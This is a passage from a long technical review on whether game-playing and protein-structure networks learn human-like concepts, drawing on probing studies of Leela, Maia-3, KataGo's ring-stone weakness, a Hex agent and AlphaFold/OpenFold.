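| An opponent's piece that a pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
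| A square that the player's bishop can reach | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| A possible exchange of queens | 74.6% | 49.5% |
| A check that forces the loss of a rook or queen | 71.5% | 11.6% |
| A square where the opponent's queen threatens mate in one | 67.0% | 10.0% |

Simple features match human concepts almost perfectly, but tactical features match them much less well. Lin and colleagues suggest that low recall often means the network splits a concept into several finer ones. If so, Leela represents the human concept of a mate threat only as a set of special cases. A probe for mate threats could combine these cases and score well without revealing the split.

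The researchers also changed feature activations to see how this affected BT4's move probabilities. In one position, White can give checkmate by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen, but BT4 gives this move a probability of only 28.8 per cent. One of its features marks squares that an enemy rook defends along a rank. When the researchers copied this feature's activation onto h7, as if a rook were defending the pawn, the probability of the checkmate fell to 9.3 per cent. The feature therefore influences the move in the way its label suggests.

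White's pawn on g2 plays no part in the checkmate, yet removing it raised the probability of the winning move to 91.7 per cent. Switching off the feature that detects the pawn raised it to 90.6 per cent. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the network giving too much weight to defence, which fits the cautious play in the forgotten puzzles. This is a single position, and such failures are rare, since BT4 solves 99.6 per cent of mate-in-one puzzles.

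The team selected the features in the table, so the table doesn't show what share of BT4's features are human concepts. *Chessformer* comes closer to an estimate for Maia-3, a transformer that predicts what human players will do. The researchers trained a similar auxiliary network on two of its middle layers and looked at the first 20 features from each, which are in arbitrary order. They describe 38 of these features. Six have no interpretation, one has only a partial one, and the rest include a knight pinned by a bishop, a king in danger of mate on the back rank, a square that pawns of both colours control and a square for blocking an enemy pawn.

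That is a high proportion, but people gave these labels after looking at the strongest examples, without the precision and recall tests that Lin and colleagues used. The researchers also chose these layers partly because earlier trials suggested they were the easiest to interpret. Some labels join unrelated things, such as "either a rook in the corner or a center pawn movement option". Maia-3 is also much weaker evidence than Leela of what chess itself requires, because it learned from human games and may have picked up pins and back-rank mates from people who play with them in mind.

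### Stockfish's small network

Stockfish uses a third design, with neither deep convolutions nor attention. *Chess AI* (2021) describes the evaluation network that Stockfish adopted in version 12, which has four layers and runs fast on an ordinary processor. The developers built the king's importance into the input, which lists where each piece stands in relation to the kings. The network can be this small because Stockfish's search does most of the looking ahead.

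The network was trained to predict the output of Stockfish's older, hand-written evaluation function after a moderately deep search. The network that Pálsson and Björnsson probed for concepts in 2023 had therefore learned from formulas written by people. Finding mobility or king safety in it is weak evidence that different architectures converge on the same concepts, because representing the formulas' terms would help any network imitate them.

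### Which differences come from the architecture

The table sets these networks beside AlphaZero.

| Network | Architecture | Training signal | Concepts found |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Convolutional, 20 layers | Self-play with tree search | Material, king safety, mobility, mate threats and many others decodable; some fade with depth |
| DeepMind's transformer without search | Transformer that reads the position as text, 270M parameters | Stockfish 16's evaluations of human games | Six strategic concepts partly decodable in early layers, near chance in late ones |
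| Leela, look-ahead studies | Transformer with one token per square, 109M parameters | Self-play with tree search | Future moves decodable and used; choices depend on safety and threats |
| Leela BT4 | Larger transformer with one token per square | Self-play with tree search | Features for piece movement, captures and mate threats; some shown to affect moves |
| Maia-3 | Transformer with one token per square, 79M parameters | Moves and results of human games | Features labelled as pins, weak kings and contested squares; use not tested |
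| Stockfish's evaluation network | Four layers, with inputs relative to the kings | Stockfish's hand-written evaluation after a search | Concepts may come from the training target |

AlphaZero and the Leela transformers are the fairest pair to compare, because both learned from self-play with tree search. Both represent how pieces move and where there is a threat of mate, so these concepts don't depend on convolution. The comparison is less complete for broad concepts such as king safety. Researchers have decoded king safety from AlphaZero's activations, but for Leela they have only shown that its moves tend to favour king safety.

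The architecture most clearly affects where and how early a network combines information. One feature in BT4's first attention layer is active on the opponent's queen and draws information from the player's own queen. Its recall is 100 per cent, so it evidently connects the two queens at any distance. AlphaZero can't do this in its first block, where information travels at most three squares.

Leela's design also explains why it gathers information on the squares of a move. Lin and colleagues found that the features with the most influence on a move become concentrated on its starting and landing squares, almost completely by the last layer. Leela computes its output for a move from only those two squares, so this has to happen whatever the network has learned about chess. AlphaZero computes its output for a move from the starting square alone. If the same reasoning applies, the most influential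 features should end up there, but nobody seems to have checked.

The other differences in the table have too many possible causes to attribute to any one. The text-reading transformer differs from AlphaZero in data, target, input and architecture, and its probes were trained on far fewer positions. Leela's look-ahead has no counterpart in AlphaZero's row because McGrath and colleagues didn't test for it. Leela and Maia-3 have similar architectures, so differences between their features would more likely come from Leela learning from self-play and Maia-3 from people, but the two teams used different methods on different layers.

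*Chessformer* compares a convolutional Leela with a transformer of almost the same size, but only on strength and speed. Running the full list of probes used on AlphaZero on every layer of both networks, with an untrained copy of each as a control, would show whether the broad concepts appear in both architectures. The two networks would first have to be trained on the same games.

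## Go and Hex: concepts learned late, dropped or missed

If strong play in chess requires certain concepts, strong play in other board games should too. Self-play programs for Go and Hex learned much of what human players know. But AlphaGo Zero learned one idea that beginners are taught only late in its training, and the best Go programs lose to a trick that amateurs can defend against.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19×19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board wins. Stones of the same colour connected along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the whole group by filling the last one. A group is alive if the opponent can never capture it, usually because it surrounds two separate empty points that the opponent can't both fill.

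### Corner sequences that came and went

Joseki are standard corner sequences that Go players regard as fair to both sides. Silver and colleagues found five well-known joseki in the 4.9 million games that AlphaGo Zero played against itself over about three days, and recorded when each first occurred. After 10 hours, the program most often played a weak corner move. After 47 hours, it most often played the 3-3 invasion, a move deep into the opponent's corner that professionals also play. Later it switched to a variation that human players had not known.

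The joseki that AlphaGo Zero favoured are better evidence than the first occurrence of each joseki, because a competent program will try many sequences at least once over millions of games. Even so, a joseki is a series of moves rather than a concept. A program may drop one sequence for another that is about equally good, as with replies to the Ruy Lopez in chess, so an abandoned joseki doesn't show that AlphaGo Zero rejected the ideas behind it.

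The self-play games also changed during training. After 3 hours, the program concentrated on capturing stones, much as human beginners do. After 19 hours, its games showed the basics of life and death, influence and territory. DeepMind based these descriptions on the games, not on probes of the network, so they cover how the program played rather than what its network represented.

### Why ladders came late

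Silver and colleagues were surprised that AlphaGo Zero understood ladders only "much later in training", since a ladder is one of the first things people learn in Go. A ladder starts when White leaves a black stone with a single liberty. Black extends the stone and has two liberties, White fills one of them, and Black has to extend again. The black group grows diagonally across the board like a staircase. If it reaches the edge, it runs out of room and White captures it. If it first runs into another black stone, it usually gains enough liberties to escape. A single stone can therefore decide a fight that starts in the opposite corner.

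Convolution could explain the delay. Carrying information from one corner of a Go board to the opposite corner takes 18 convolutions. AlphaGo Zero's 20 blocks contain about 40, which is enough, but the network has to learn to pass the information on separately at each layer. If so, the network should learn short ladders first and long ones much later.

The search may also explain why AlphaGo Zero learned ladders late. Each diagonal step of a ladder takes four moves, so a ladder that crosses twelve lines takes 48. AlphaGo Zero's search ran 1,600 simulations per move, which is plenty for one forced line of 48 moves, but only if the network already gives the forced moves most of the probability. Early in training it doesn't, and the search spreads out over other moves long before it reaches the end of the ladder. A person can follow the ladder one step at a time, and usually has a teacher who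 points it out.

In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) come closest to testing the convolution explanation. They trained two ten-block Go networks, one with only convolutional residual blocks and the other with transformer blocks in three of the ten places. They froze both networks, added an output to each, and trained only that output to predict whether a group would escape from a ladder. On 166,500 test ladders, the convolutional network was right 59 per cent of the time and the mixed network 80 per cent.

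So attention does seem to make ladders easier to read from a network. But this doesn't explain why AlphaGo Zero learned them late:

- Both networks learned from a million human games, and Ju and colleagues measured ladders only after training. They did not compare when the two designs learn ladders in self-play.
- Ten residual blocks contain 20 convolutions, barely more than the 18 needed to cross the board. AlphaGo Zero had twice as many, so distance was a smaller obstacle for it.
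- The scoring counts hesitant predictions as wrong. The output runs from −1 for capture to 1 for escape, and anything between −0.5 and 0.5 is an error. Some of the gap may be a difference in confidence.
- The margin of error, about a quarter of a percentage point, is what one would expect from the number of test ladders alone. It says nothing about how much the result would vary if the same network were trained again.

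Nobody appears to have tested this directly by training both designs through self-play and recording when each one learns ladders of different lengths.

Convolutional networks can learn ladders. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* examines Leela Zero, another convolutional self-play program, and identifies a very small set of components that are causally responsible for its judgement of ladders, which is evidence that the network uses the concept. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, is less useful here because its developer included in its input a map of the stones that a ladder can capture.

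### Misjudging a ring of stones

KataGo plays far better than any human professional under normal conditions. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of against itself, and could query KataGo's network during its own search. The first adversary won on a technicality by getting KataGo to pass too early. Wang and colleagues blocked this trick and trained a new adversary, which found a real weakness.

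The new adversary builds a small group inside KataGo's area. KataGo surrounds the group, connecting its own stones into a large ring. The adversary meanwhile surrounds the ring from outside and fills its liberties. KataGo could save the ring if it reacted in time, but for most of the game it estimates its winning chance at over 99 per cent. It often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

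The adversary won 97 per cent of 1,000 games when KataGo's search visited 4,096 positions per move, more than enough for superhuman play. The adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer. The same adversary loses to amateurs, so it must be exploiting a specific gap in KataGo's knowledge.

The same gap exists in other programs. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, another superhuman program. A weak amateur would be expected to win no games against either program. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the adversary's method from the game records. Playing without computer help, he won over 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at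 the start, a handicap with which a professional would beat anyone.

These programs can't reliably tell whether a ring of stones is alive. Under the rules of Go, a ring's liberties are the empty points next to it, as for any other group. KataGo evidently has something close to a concept of whether a group is alive, because it judges most groups extremely well, but its version fails when the group forms a large ring.

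### Counting the same liberties twice

David Wu, KataGo's developer, proposed an explanation in a 2023 discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. He suspects that the network counts liberties by passing messages along a group. In each layer, a stone adds its own liberties to the total it has received from one side and passes the sum on to the other. For a line of stones, write $\ell_i$ for the number of liberties next to stone $i$, and suppose that no two stones share a liberty. After $k+1$ layers, the total that stone $i$ passes to the right is

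$$m_i^{(k+1)} = \ell_i + m_{i-1}^{(k)}$$

with a matching rule for messages to the left. Each stone estimates the group's liberties by adding its own to the totals that arrive from both sides. Take five stones in a row with 1, 0, 2, 0 and 1 liberties. The middle stone has 2 of its own and receives 1 from each side, which gives the correct total of 4.

Suppose 20 stones form a ring with only three liberties in all. After 20 layers, the messages have travelled all the way round. A stone with no liberties of its own has received a count of 3 from each side, so its estimate is 6. After 40 layers, the messages have gone round twice and the estimate is 12, so a group three moves from capture looks very safe. To avoid this, the network would need more capacity to track which liberties it had already counted.

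Wu's best evidence comes from edited positions. KataGo misjudges a surrounded group inside a closed ring, but the error goes away if he breaks the ring while keeping the inner group surrounded. He estimates that large rings whose survival is in doubt occur in fewer than one game in a thousand. The faulty count would then be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, so training would do little to correct it. When the KataGo project started a few tenths of a per cent of its self-play games from positions with rings, the network became much better at evaluating many such positions within two months.

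To find the source of the error, Wang and colleagues compared the network's activations on a position containing a ring and on one where changing a single stone breaks the ring. The activations were fairly similar up to layer 25, but a few channels differed strongly in layer 26. Training on ring positions changed the same channels in a similar way. This links those channels to the error but doesn't show what they compute. If the liberty count built up from layer to layer, as in Wu's account, the difference might be expected to grow gradually, so the sudden change fits that account only loosely.

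Wu said he was over 70 per cent confident but acknowledged that he had no direct confirmation. If he is right, a probe of the activations should find an accurate liberty count for groups without rings and too high a count for rings, with the excess growing with depth. Haoxing Du, who had studied Leela Zero's network, said in the same discussion that one group had studied a problem related to liberty counting but hadn't got very far.

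Another participant saw the failure as evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis, because KataGo had learned a concept close to liberties but not identical to it. Wu replied that ordinary games almost never distinguish between two simple concepts: the set of empty points next to a group, and a running total along the group's stones, which is less elegant but easier to compute. If Wu is right, the rules of a game determine a learner's concepts only to the extent that its training positions make the differences between concepts matter.

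### A transformer with the same weakness

The strong Go programs that lost to the ring attack all seem to have used convolutional networks, so convolution was an obvious possible cause. Wu was unsure whether a transformer would do better. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this by keeping KataGo's training recipe but replacing its convolutional network with a 16-layer vision transformer, a design from image recognition. The transformer learned only from games against itself, so it couldn't have copied the error from a convolutional program.

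With 32,768 visits per move, the transformer won two of three games against Go professionals. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, rates it just short of superhuman at that setting. But it lost 78 per cent of its games to a version of the adversary that the team had trained further against it. It also lost 2.5 per cent to the original adversary, which had never played a transformer. It misjudged rings on boards as small as 11×11.

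Tseng and colleagues also tested two defences that keep the convolutional network: KataGo's own training on ring positions, and a nine-round contest in which the program and the adversary took turns learning to beat each other. The table includes the 2022 KataGo for comparison. Most figures come from Wang and Tseng and their colleagues, and the 27 per cent is from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the non-profit institute behind much of this work.

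| Program under attack | Adversary | Visits per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | Original | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | Retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | Retrained | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more such positions | Retrained | 65,536 | 56% |
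| KataGo after nine rounds against adversaries | From the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | Original | 512 | 2.5% |
| Transformer | Retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

Each defence worked well against the adversaries the program had already met, then failed against a new one. Most of the new attacks also used rings, but of a different size or with a different arrangement of stones inside. People find all these versions about equally easy to defend against. The programs seem to have learned particular kinds of ring instead of the general concept, as the theory of fractured representations would predict.

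The transformer result rules out convolution as a necessary cause, but the experiment by Ju and colleagues suggests that it still makes some difference. They started 720 games from positions that already contained a ring. The original adversary beat the convolutional network in 70 per cent of them and the mixed network in 24 per cent. However, they did not retrain the adversary against the mixed network, and Tseng's transformer also looked quite safe against an adversary that had not trained against it.

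Ju and colleagues also had both networks predict who would own the stones in the rings, on a scale from −1 for White to 1 for Black. The average squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the mixed one. Always answering 0 would give an error of 1, so even the mixed network did slightly worse overall than that. If every answer were −1 or 1, each wrong one would have an error of 4, and the convolutional network would be wrong about 65 per cent of the time and the mixed one about 27 per cent, which is close to the share of games they lost.

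Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead. A program that plays only itself has no opponent who exploits its errors, so its training may never expose them. But Ju's convolutional network learned from human games and also misjudged rings, so self-play doesn't seem to be necessary either, although the network was small and general weakness may explain some of its errors. Large rings in danger are rare in both self-play and human games. This rarity is the other part of Wu's explanation, and it holds up better against the transformer test than the part about convolution.

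Transformers have since become much stronger at Go. In 2024, Tseng's transformer was weaker than a convolutional program with the same computing budget. In 9×9 experiments by Ju and colleagues, a network made only of transformer blocks won 40 per cent of its games against a set of KataGo models, while one made only of residual blocks won 55 per cent. But on 29 July 2026, the KataGo project published its first official release with support for transformers, describing the new models as stronger and more efficient than all its earlier ones. On 25 August, it announced that its self-play would soon switch to them. KataGo's convolutional networks remained vulnerable to ring attacks even as they became stronger. No one appears to have published a ring attack trained against the new models, so it is unknown whether they are vulnerable too.

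### Hex on a network without a board

Chess and Go programs usually have the geometry of the board built into the network, but the Hex agent that Lovering and colleagues studied does not. Its network takes the 9×9 board as a plain list of cells and connects every cell to every unit of the first layer, so it isn't told which cells are neighbours.

The Hex agent learned the geometry of the board. Each cell has its own list of weights in the first layer, and Lovering and colleagues measured how similar these lists were for different pairs of cells. By the 15th of 20 training checkpoints, the most similar pairs were almost exactly the true neighbours on the board. The researchers also found that the agent learned the geometry and the concepts at about the same time, rather than the geometry first.

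The Hex researchers probed for nine concepts that players teach each other. The simplest is the bridge, two stones with two empty cells between them, either of which would connect the stones. If the opponent fills one cell, the player fills the other, so the stones are effectively connected. Three larger patterns work similarly in the middle of the board, and a fifth connects a stone to the edge. Two more concern ladders, which in Hex run along an edge. One lets the attacker break through, and the other lets the defender stop the attack. The last two are about cells not worth filling. A dead cell can't affect the result, whichever player fills it, and a captured cell is one that a player can make dead.

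For each concept, the team generated 2,500 boards by placing the pattern in different positions and adding random enemy stones. For the boards without the concept, they scattered the pattern's stones. Probes found all the connecting patterns more accurately on real boards than on scrambled ones. The difference was smaller for the two ladder patterns, probably because they occur only along the edges and a probe can recognise them even on a scrambled board.

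The Hex agent has no convolutions, which shows that a network can learn human concepts in a board game without them. It also helps explain an earlier result from chess, where threats become readable only after several layers, partly because convolutions carry information across the board slowly. The Hex agent's first layer already combines information from the whole board. Yet probes were best at finding immediately winning patterns, whose stones were already connected to both edges, in the last layers. Patterns that were useful only in the long term were easiest to find in the middle layers. Distance across the board can't explain this order, so it must come from the amount of computation required or from the need to choose a move.

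### When the Hex agent uses a concept

Lovering and colleagues built 100 boards for each connecting pattern to test whether the agent used it. On a bridge board, Black's two bridge stones are connected to Black's two edges, and White has a chain that would win if it broke through the bridge. The test makes White play into one of the bridge's two empty cells. Black wins by replying in the other cell and loses with any other reply. By the end of training, the agent passed these tests for every pattern.

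The researchers concede that the agent could pass these tests with only a general idea of blocking, because the right move on every board stops a chain that is about to win. Pass rates differed somewhat between patterns, which suggests that the particular pattern matters too, but the tests can't separate knowledge of the pattern from the general idea of blocking.

With tree search, the agent began to do better on these tests before the probes began to find the patterns more accurately. Lovering and colleagues infer that the search finds a pattern first and the network learns it later, as it trains to match the search's choices. This is plausible because a search can find the saving move in a bridge by looking a few moves ahead, without any concept of a bridge. The order may also depend on how they measured it. They dated each improvement from the first 5 per cent rise above the starting level,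 and the two tests use different boards and may not be equally sensitive.

Dead and captured cells had the worst results in both kinds of test. The probes found them least reliably, and at the end of training the agent still filled such cells in about a quarter of the tests. This is a basic mistake for a human player because the move achieves nothing.

The agent has less reason to avoid wasting moves, because its training rewards only the result, and a wasted move doesn't change the result once a game is decided. Lovering and colleagues noticed that the agent wastes moves mainly near the end of games, which fits this explanation. If the explanation is right, the concept is missing because of the training signal rather than the network's design. Programs that play small Hex boards perfectly could be used to check whether the agent also fills dead cells while the game is still open, when a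 wasted move can lose.

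## AlphaFold: what was built in and what was learned

The concepts useful in chess, Go and Hex depend on rules that people invented. Proteins fold according to physics, so they offer a test on a problem nobody designed. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, is the best-known case. It learned from measured structures instead of self-play, and its designers built in much more knowledge of the problem than AlphaZero's did.

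### Chains, folds and related sequences

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in twenty common kinds. Biologists call each link of the chain a residue. All residues share the same backbone atoms, but each kind has its own side chain, which may be oily, bulky or electrically charged. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein can do.

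Two patterns recur in most proteins. In an alpha helix, the backbone coils like a spring, and weak attractions called hydrogen bonds link residues about four places apart. In a beta sheet, stretches of chain called strands lie side by side, with hydrogen bonds between them. A beta hairpin is a small example, made of two strands joined by a short turn. Helices and sheets make up most of what biologists call secondary structure.

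Two residues are in contact if they are close together in the folded protein, commonly within 8 ångströms (Å). A carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. Residues in contact can be hundreds of places apart in the chain, which makes the shape hard to predict.

Evolution provides clues to these contacts. Suppose residue 20 has a positive charge and touches residue 95, which has a negative one. If a mutation makes residue 20 negative, the two repel each other and the protein may stop working, unless another mutation makes residue 95 positive. Positions in contact therefore tend to change together across related proteins from many species. Researchers collect these proteins' sequences in a multiple sequence alignment, a table with corresponding positions in the same column, and look for columns that vary together.

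### Geometry that the designers built in

AlphaFold 2 predicts the position of every atom in a protein except hydrogen, using the protein's sequence and an alignment of related sequences. In CASP14, a 2020 contest to predict structures that were not yet public, its median backbone error was 0.96 Å, against 2.8 Å for the next best method (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*).

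The network learned mainly from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of experimentally measured structures. DeepMind also used a trained copy to predict structures for about 350,000 other sequences, kept the confident predictions, and trained a new network on both sets. AlphaFold's training supplied the correct position of each atom, whereas AlphaZero's only outside feedback was the result of each game. The measured structures contain helices and sheets, so we would expect AlphaFold's predictions to contain them too. Its internal activations and the order in which it learned are more informative about convergence with human concepts.

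Most of the network is a trunk of 48 blocks. The trunk keeps a list of numbers for every residue and another for every pair of residues, known as the pair representation. Distances between real objects obey the triangle inequality: if A is 5 Å from B, and B is 6 Å from C, then A and C are at most 11 Å apart. The designers therefore let the entry for residues $i$ and $j$ draw on every third residue $k$. Leaving out some scaling steps, one of these triangle updates is

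$$\mathbf{z}_{ij} \leftarrow \mathbf{z}_{ij} + W\sum_k \mathbf{a}_{ik} \odot \mathbf{b}_{jk}$$

Here the network computes $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ from the pair representation, $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and $W$ is a learned matrix. The formula is an architectural prior because it makes it easy for the network to learn numbers that behave like distances, but doesn't force it to. A second kind of triangle update uses attention. Jumper and colleagues found that networks with only one of the two kinds still predict structures accurately, though less accurately than networks with both.

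After the trunk, a structure module gives each residue $k$ a position $\mathbf{t}_k$ and an orientation $R_k$. A protein has the same structure whichever way it is turned, and the designers built this symmetry in by working with positions as seen from each residue. From residue $k$, an atom at $\mathbf{x}$ has the coordinates $R_k^{-1}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{t}_k)$. If the whole protein is rotated by $Q$ and shifted by $\mathbf{s}$, these become

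$$(QR_k)^{-1}\big(Q\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{s} - Q\mathbf{t}_k - \mathbf{s}\big) = R_k^{-1}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{t}_k)$$

The rotation and the shift cancel, so the network doesn't have to relearn each structure in every orientation. Convolution does something similar for patterns that appear in different places on a chessboard.

Oddly, the designers did not build in the chain: the network receives the order of the residues but has to learn that neighbours stay attached. All residues start at the same point and move independently, and the network often pulls neighbours apart while it refines a structure. A penalty late in training discourages such breaks, and a final step with a conventional physics program repairs any that remain.

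### The order in which OpenFold learned

DeepMind did not release AlphaFold 2's training code. In *OpenFold* (2024), Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues rebuilt the system with the same computations, trained it from scratch and matched its accuracy. The new network reached about 90 per cent of its final accuracy in the first 3 per cent of its training time.

Ahdritz and colleagues then examined its predictions during training. They scored the predicted overall shape from 0 to 100, both for whole proteins and for short fragments. After 1,000 steps, fragments of ten residues scored above 50 and whole proteins below 10. By step 3,000, fragments scored about 90 and whole proteins about 70. In the fully trained network, the gap was ten points.

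Ahdritz and colleagues tracked secondary structure with DSSP, a standard program that identifies helices and sheets from their hydrogen bonds. Helices appeared first, then sheets, then rarer patterns. Most individual helices went from unrecognised to complete almost at once. DSSP recognised them only after the protein's overall shape was nearly right, even though the network had learned short fragments before whole proteins. These findings are compatible because DSSP needs precise atom positions. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that a fragment can have roughly the shape of a helix long before its hydrogen bonds are in place.

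The order roughly follows how common each pattern is, so it may reflect the training data's statistics more than anything about folding. The values of chess pieces, which come up in almost every game, were also among the first things self-play programs learned.

The early predictions also grew in an odd order, first along a line, then across a plane, and then into three dimensions. Each stage resembled a flattened version of the network's later prediction. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for more research on how networks change during training, presents this as an open problem about networks' bias towards simple solutions. Proteins don't pass through a flat stage when they fold, so this order is unlikely to come from physics. It could come from the network's design, since the structure module starts with every residue at one point, or from the training signal, since getting the longest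 dimension right removes the most error.

According to *Deep learning for protein structure prediction and design*, a review of the field, independent training runs of OpenFold tended to progress similarly. As with AlphaZero's repeated runs, this rules out luck as the explanation but doesn't separate the effect of the problem from that of the architecture.

### Training on few proteins, or only some kinds

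Ahdritz and colleagues also trained OpenFold on much less data. The table shows how accurately it predicted local distances in a set of recently measured proteins, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training structures | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full set, early in training | 0.83 |
| 10,000 random chains | 0.81 |
| 1,000 random chains | 0.64 |
| About 2,000 chains from 5% of fold types | 0.57 |
| 15,400 chains, mostly helical | 0.69 |
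| 21,100 chains, mostly sheets | 0.71 |

The last two rows are the most relevant to concepts. A network trained on very few sheets still predicts ordinary proteins fairly well. Given a protein made mostly of sheets, the network trained mostly on helices didn't fail completely, but it formed the sheets poorly and put a small helix where none belonged. In another protein, it gave the regions with sheets about the right shape, but not precisely enough for DSSP to detect them. So the network can place strands roughly after training on hardly any examples, but seems to need more to get the exact bonding pattern. The mostly helical training set did contain some sheets, so the network had some examples to learn from.

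The researchers conclude that OpenFold learns from local patterns rather than from whole folds, and they also credit its architecture. With 1,000 chains, OpenFold scored slightly above the median of 0.62 that the first AlphaFold achieved in the 2018 contest after training on about a hundred times as much data. The comparison is rough because the two scores come from different proteins. The first AlphaFold also had a quite different design, which *Before and after AlphaFold2* describes. It used a convolutional network to predict distances between residues, then a separate optimisation to find a structure that fits them.

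The alignment may also explain some of this success. Ahdritz and colleagues point out that older methods could infer a good deal of structure from alignments without training on measured structures. If the alignment already shows which strands lie side by side, a network can position them without a concept of a sheet.

### Evidence for a learned energy function

A protein's sequence should be enough to determine its shape, because most proteins settle into a state of low free energy. To predict the shape from sequence alone, a program needs a function that scores candidate shapes and a way to search through an enormous number of them. *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold* (Roney and Ovchinnikov, 2022) suggests that AlphaFold has learned the scoring function and relies on the multiple sequence alignment for the search.

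They tested this without giving AlphaFold the alignment. AlphaFold can take known structures of related proteins as templates, and they used a decoy as the template instead, meaning a candidate structure that might be right or wrong. They hid the decoy's own sequence and most of its side chains, then scored the decoy by multiplying AlphaFold's two confidence scores by the similarity between the decoy and AlphaFold's output. With invented numbers, a decoy that AlphaFold barely changes might score 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.68, while one that it changes a lot with equal confidence might score 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36.

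One test compared how well AlphaFold ranked thousands of decoy structures for each of 133 proteins with the rankings from Rosetta, whose energy function people designed by hand, and DeepAccNet, a network built for this task. Each decoy's similarity to the true structure is measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Rank correlation with true quality | Similarity of top-ranked decoy to the true structure |
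|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | 0.925 | 0.933 |
| DeepAccNet | 0.831 | 0.917 |
| Rosetta | 0.760 | 0.901 |

Without an alignment or a template, AlphaFold's own predictions for these proteins had an average similarity of only 0.408, so it could recognise good structures that it couldn't find. Memorisation might explain part of this, because many of the 133 proteins may have been in its training data. But it also beat every competing ranking method on the CASP14 proteins, which were new to it.

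AlphaFold might also give high scores to any protein-like shape, whatever the sequence. A second experiment makes this less likely. Roney and Ovchinnikov fixed a backbone and searched for a sequence that AlphaFold scored as a good fit. On average, 29.1 per cent of the residues matched the natural protein's, about the same as energy-based design programs achieve. Random guessing among the twenty kinds of residue would match about 5 per cent.

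Roney and Ovchinnikov use "energy" loosely, for a function that has its best values near the true structure and generally tracks how likely a shape is, not for the free energy a chemist would measure. *Successful prediction of LC8 binding to intrinsically disordered proteins*, a later study of AlphaFold's binding predictions for one protein, also finds evidence of an energy function, but describes it as unlikely to resemble the natural one except near its minima.

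Ahdritz and colleagues found that OpenFold was slow to learn to rank decoys, and that briefly trained networks lacked the energy function even though they already predicted structures well. Good structure predictions therefore don't by themselves show that a network has such a function.

### Right structures, wrong pathways

If AlphaFold had learned the physics of folding more fully, it might also reproduce the route a protein takes to its final shape. Outeiral, Nissley and Deane (2022), in *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding*, tested this with eight programs and 170 proteins. In experiments, 90 of the proteins fold in a single step and 80 pass through an intermediate state. The researchers recorded the structures each program produced on the way to its final prediction and checked whether the contacts formed all at once or in stages.

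The test for seven of the programs was how often a randomly chosen protein that folds in one step ranked above a randomly chosen one that folds in several. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The best program, RoseTTAFold, reached 67.5 per cent, but ranking by chain length alone reached 73.9 per cent. For AlphaFold 2, DeepMind supplied one trajectory per protein, and these gave 61 per cent accuracy, against 66 per cent for length. The trajectories also did not match measured folding rates and intermediate structures.

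This is good evidence that the programs' intermediate structures are not folding pathways, but the study's title claims more. AlphaFold's trajectory consists of structures decoded after successive blocks of the trunk. Training rewards the network for the final structure and gives it no information about how real proteins fold, so there is little reason for the steps of its calculation to match the steps of folding. Similarly, the order of a chess network's layers doesn't show the order in which a player thinks.

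The result is also compatible with an energy function that is accurate only near its minima. With such a function, a program that starts near the correct structure will find it, but a path from farther away will not be realistic. *Predicting protein structures at any folding stage from sequence* (2026) presents FoldScape, a model that takes the stage of folding as an input and predicts partly folded structures as well as final ones. A network trained to do this would be a fairer test of whether networks learn concepts about folding pathways.

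### Binding sites that should not bind

Newer programs such as AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 also predict how proteins bind other molecules, including potential drugs. According to *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*, AlphaFold 3 placed the molecule within 2 Å of its true position in 80.5 per cent of cases on a standard benchmark, and in 93.2 per cent when the binding pocket was specified.

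A program could score this well by learning the physics of binding or by remembering which pockets hold which molecules. In 2025, *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* distinguished between the two by changing the residues around a pocket, or chemical groups on the molecule, in the programs' inputs so that charges repelled each other or atoms had no room. The programs often left the molecule in its original place, though they sometimes moved it partway out.

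Proteins that switch between two folds provide a similar test without artificial changes. AlphaFold 2 has predicted both folds for some of them. Schafer and Porter (2025) examined whether it had memorised these folds in *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations*. They used CFold, a version of the network trained on a more limited set of structures. The review *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* reports that CFold predicted 57 per cent of alternative shapes missing from its training data, mostly those with small or moderate changes. CFold consistently failed on fold switchers whose second fold it had not seen.

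These failures resemble KataGo's misjudgement of large rings of stones, which are also rare in training. Natural proteins rarely bind a molecule in a pocket that repels it, so a network gets little training on what should happen there.

### Chemistry first, distances later

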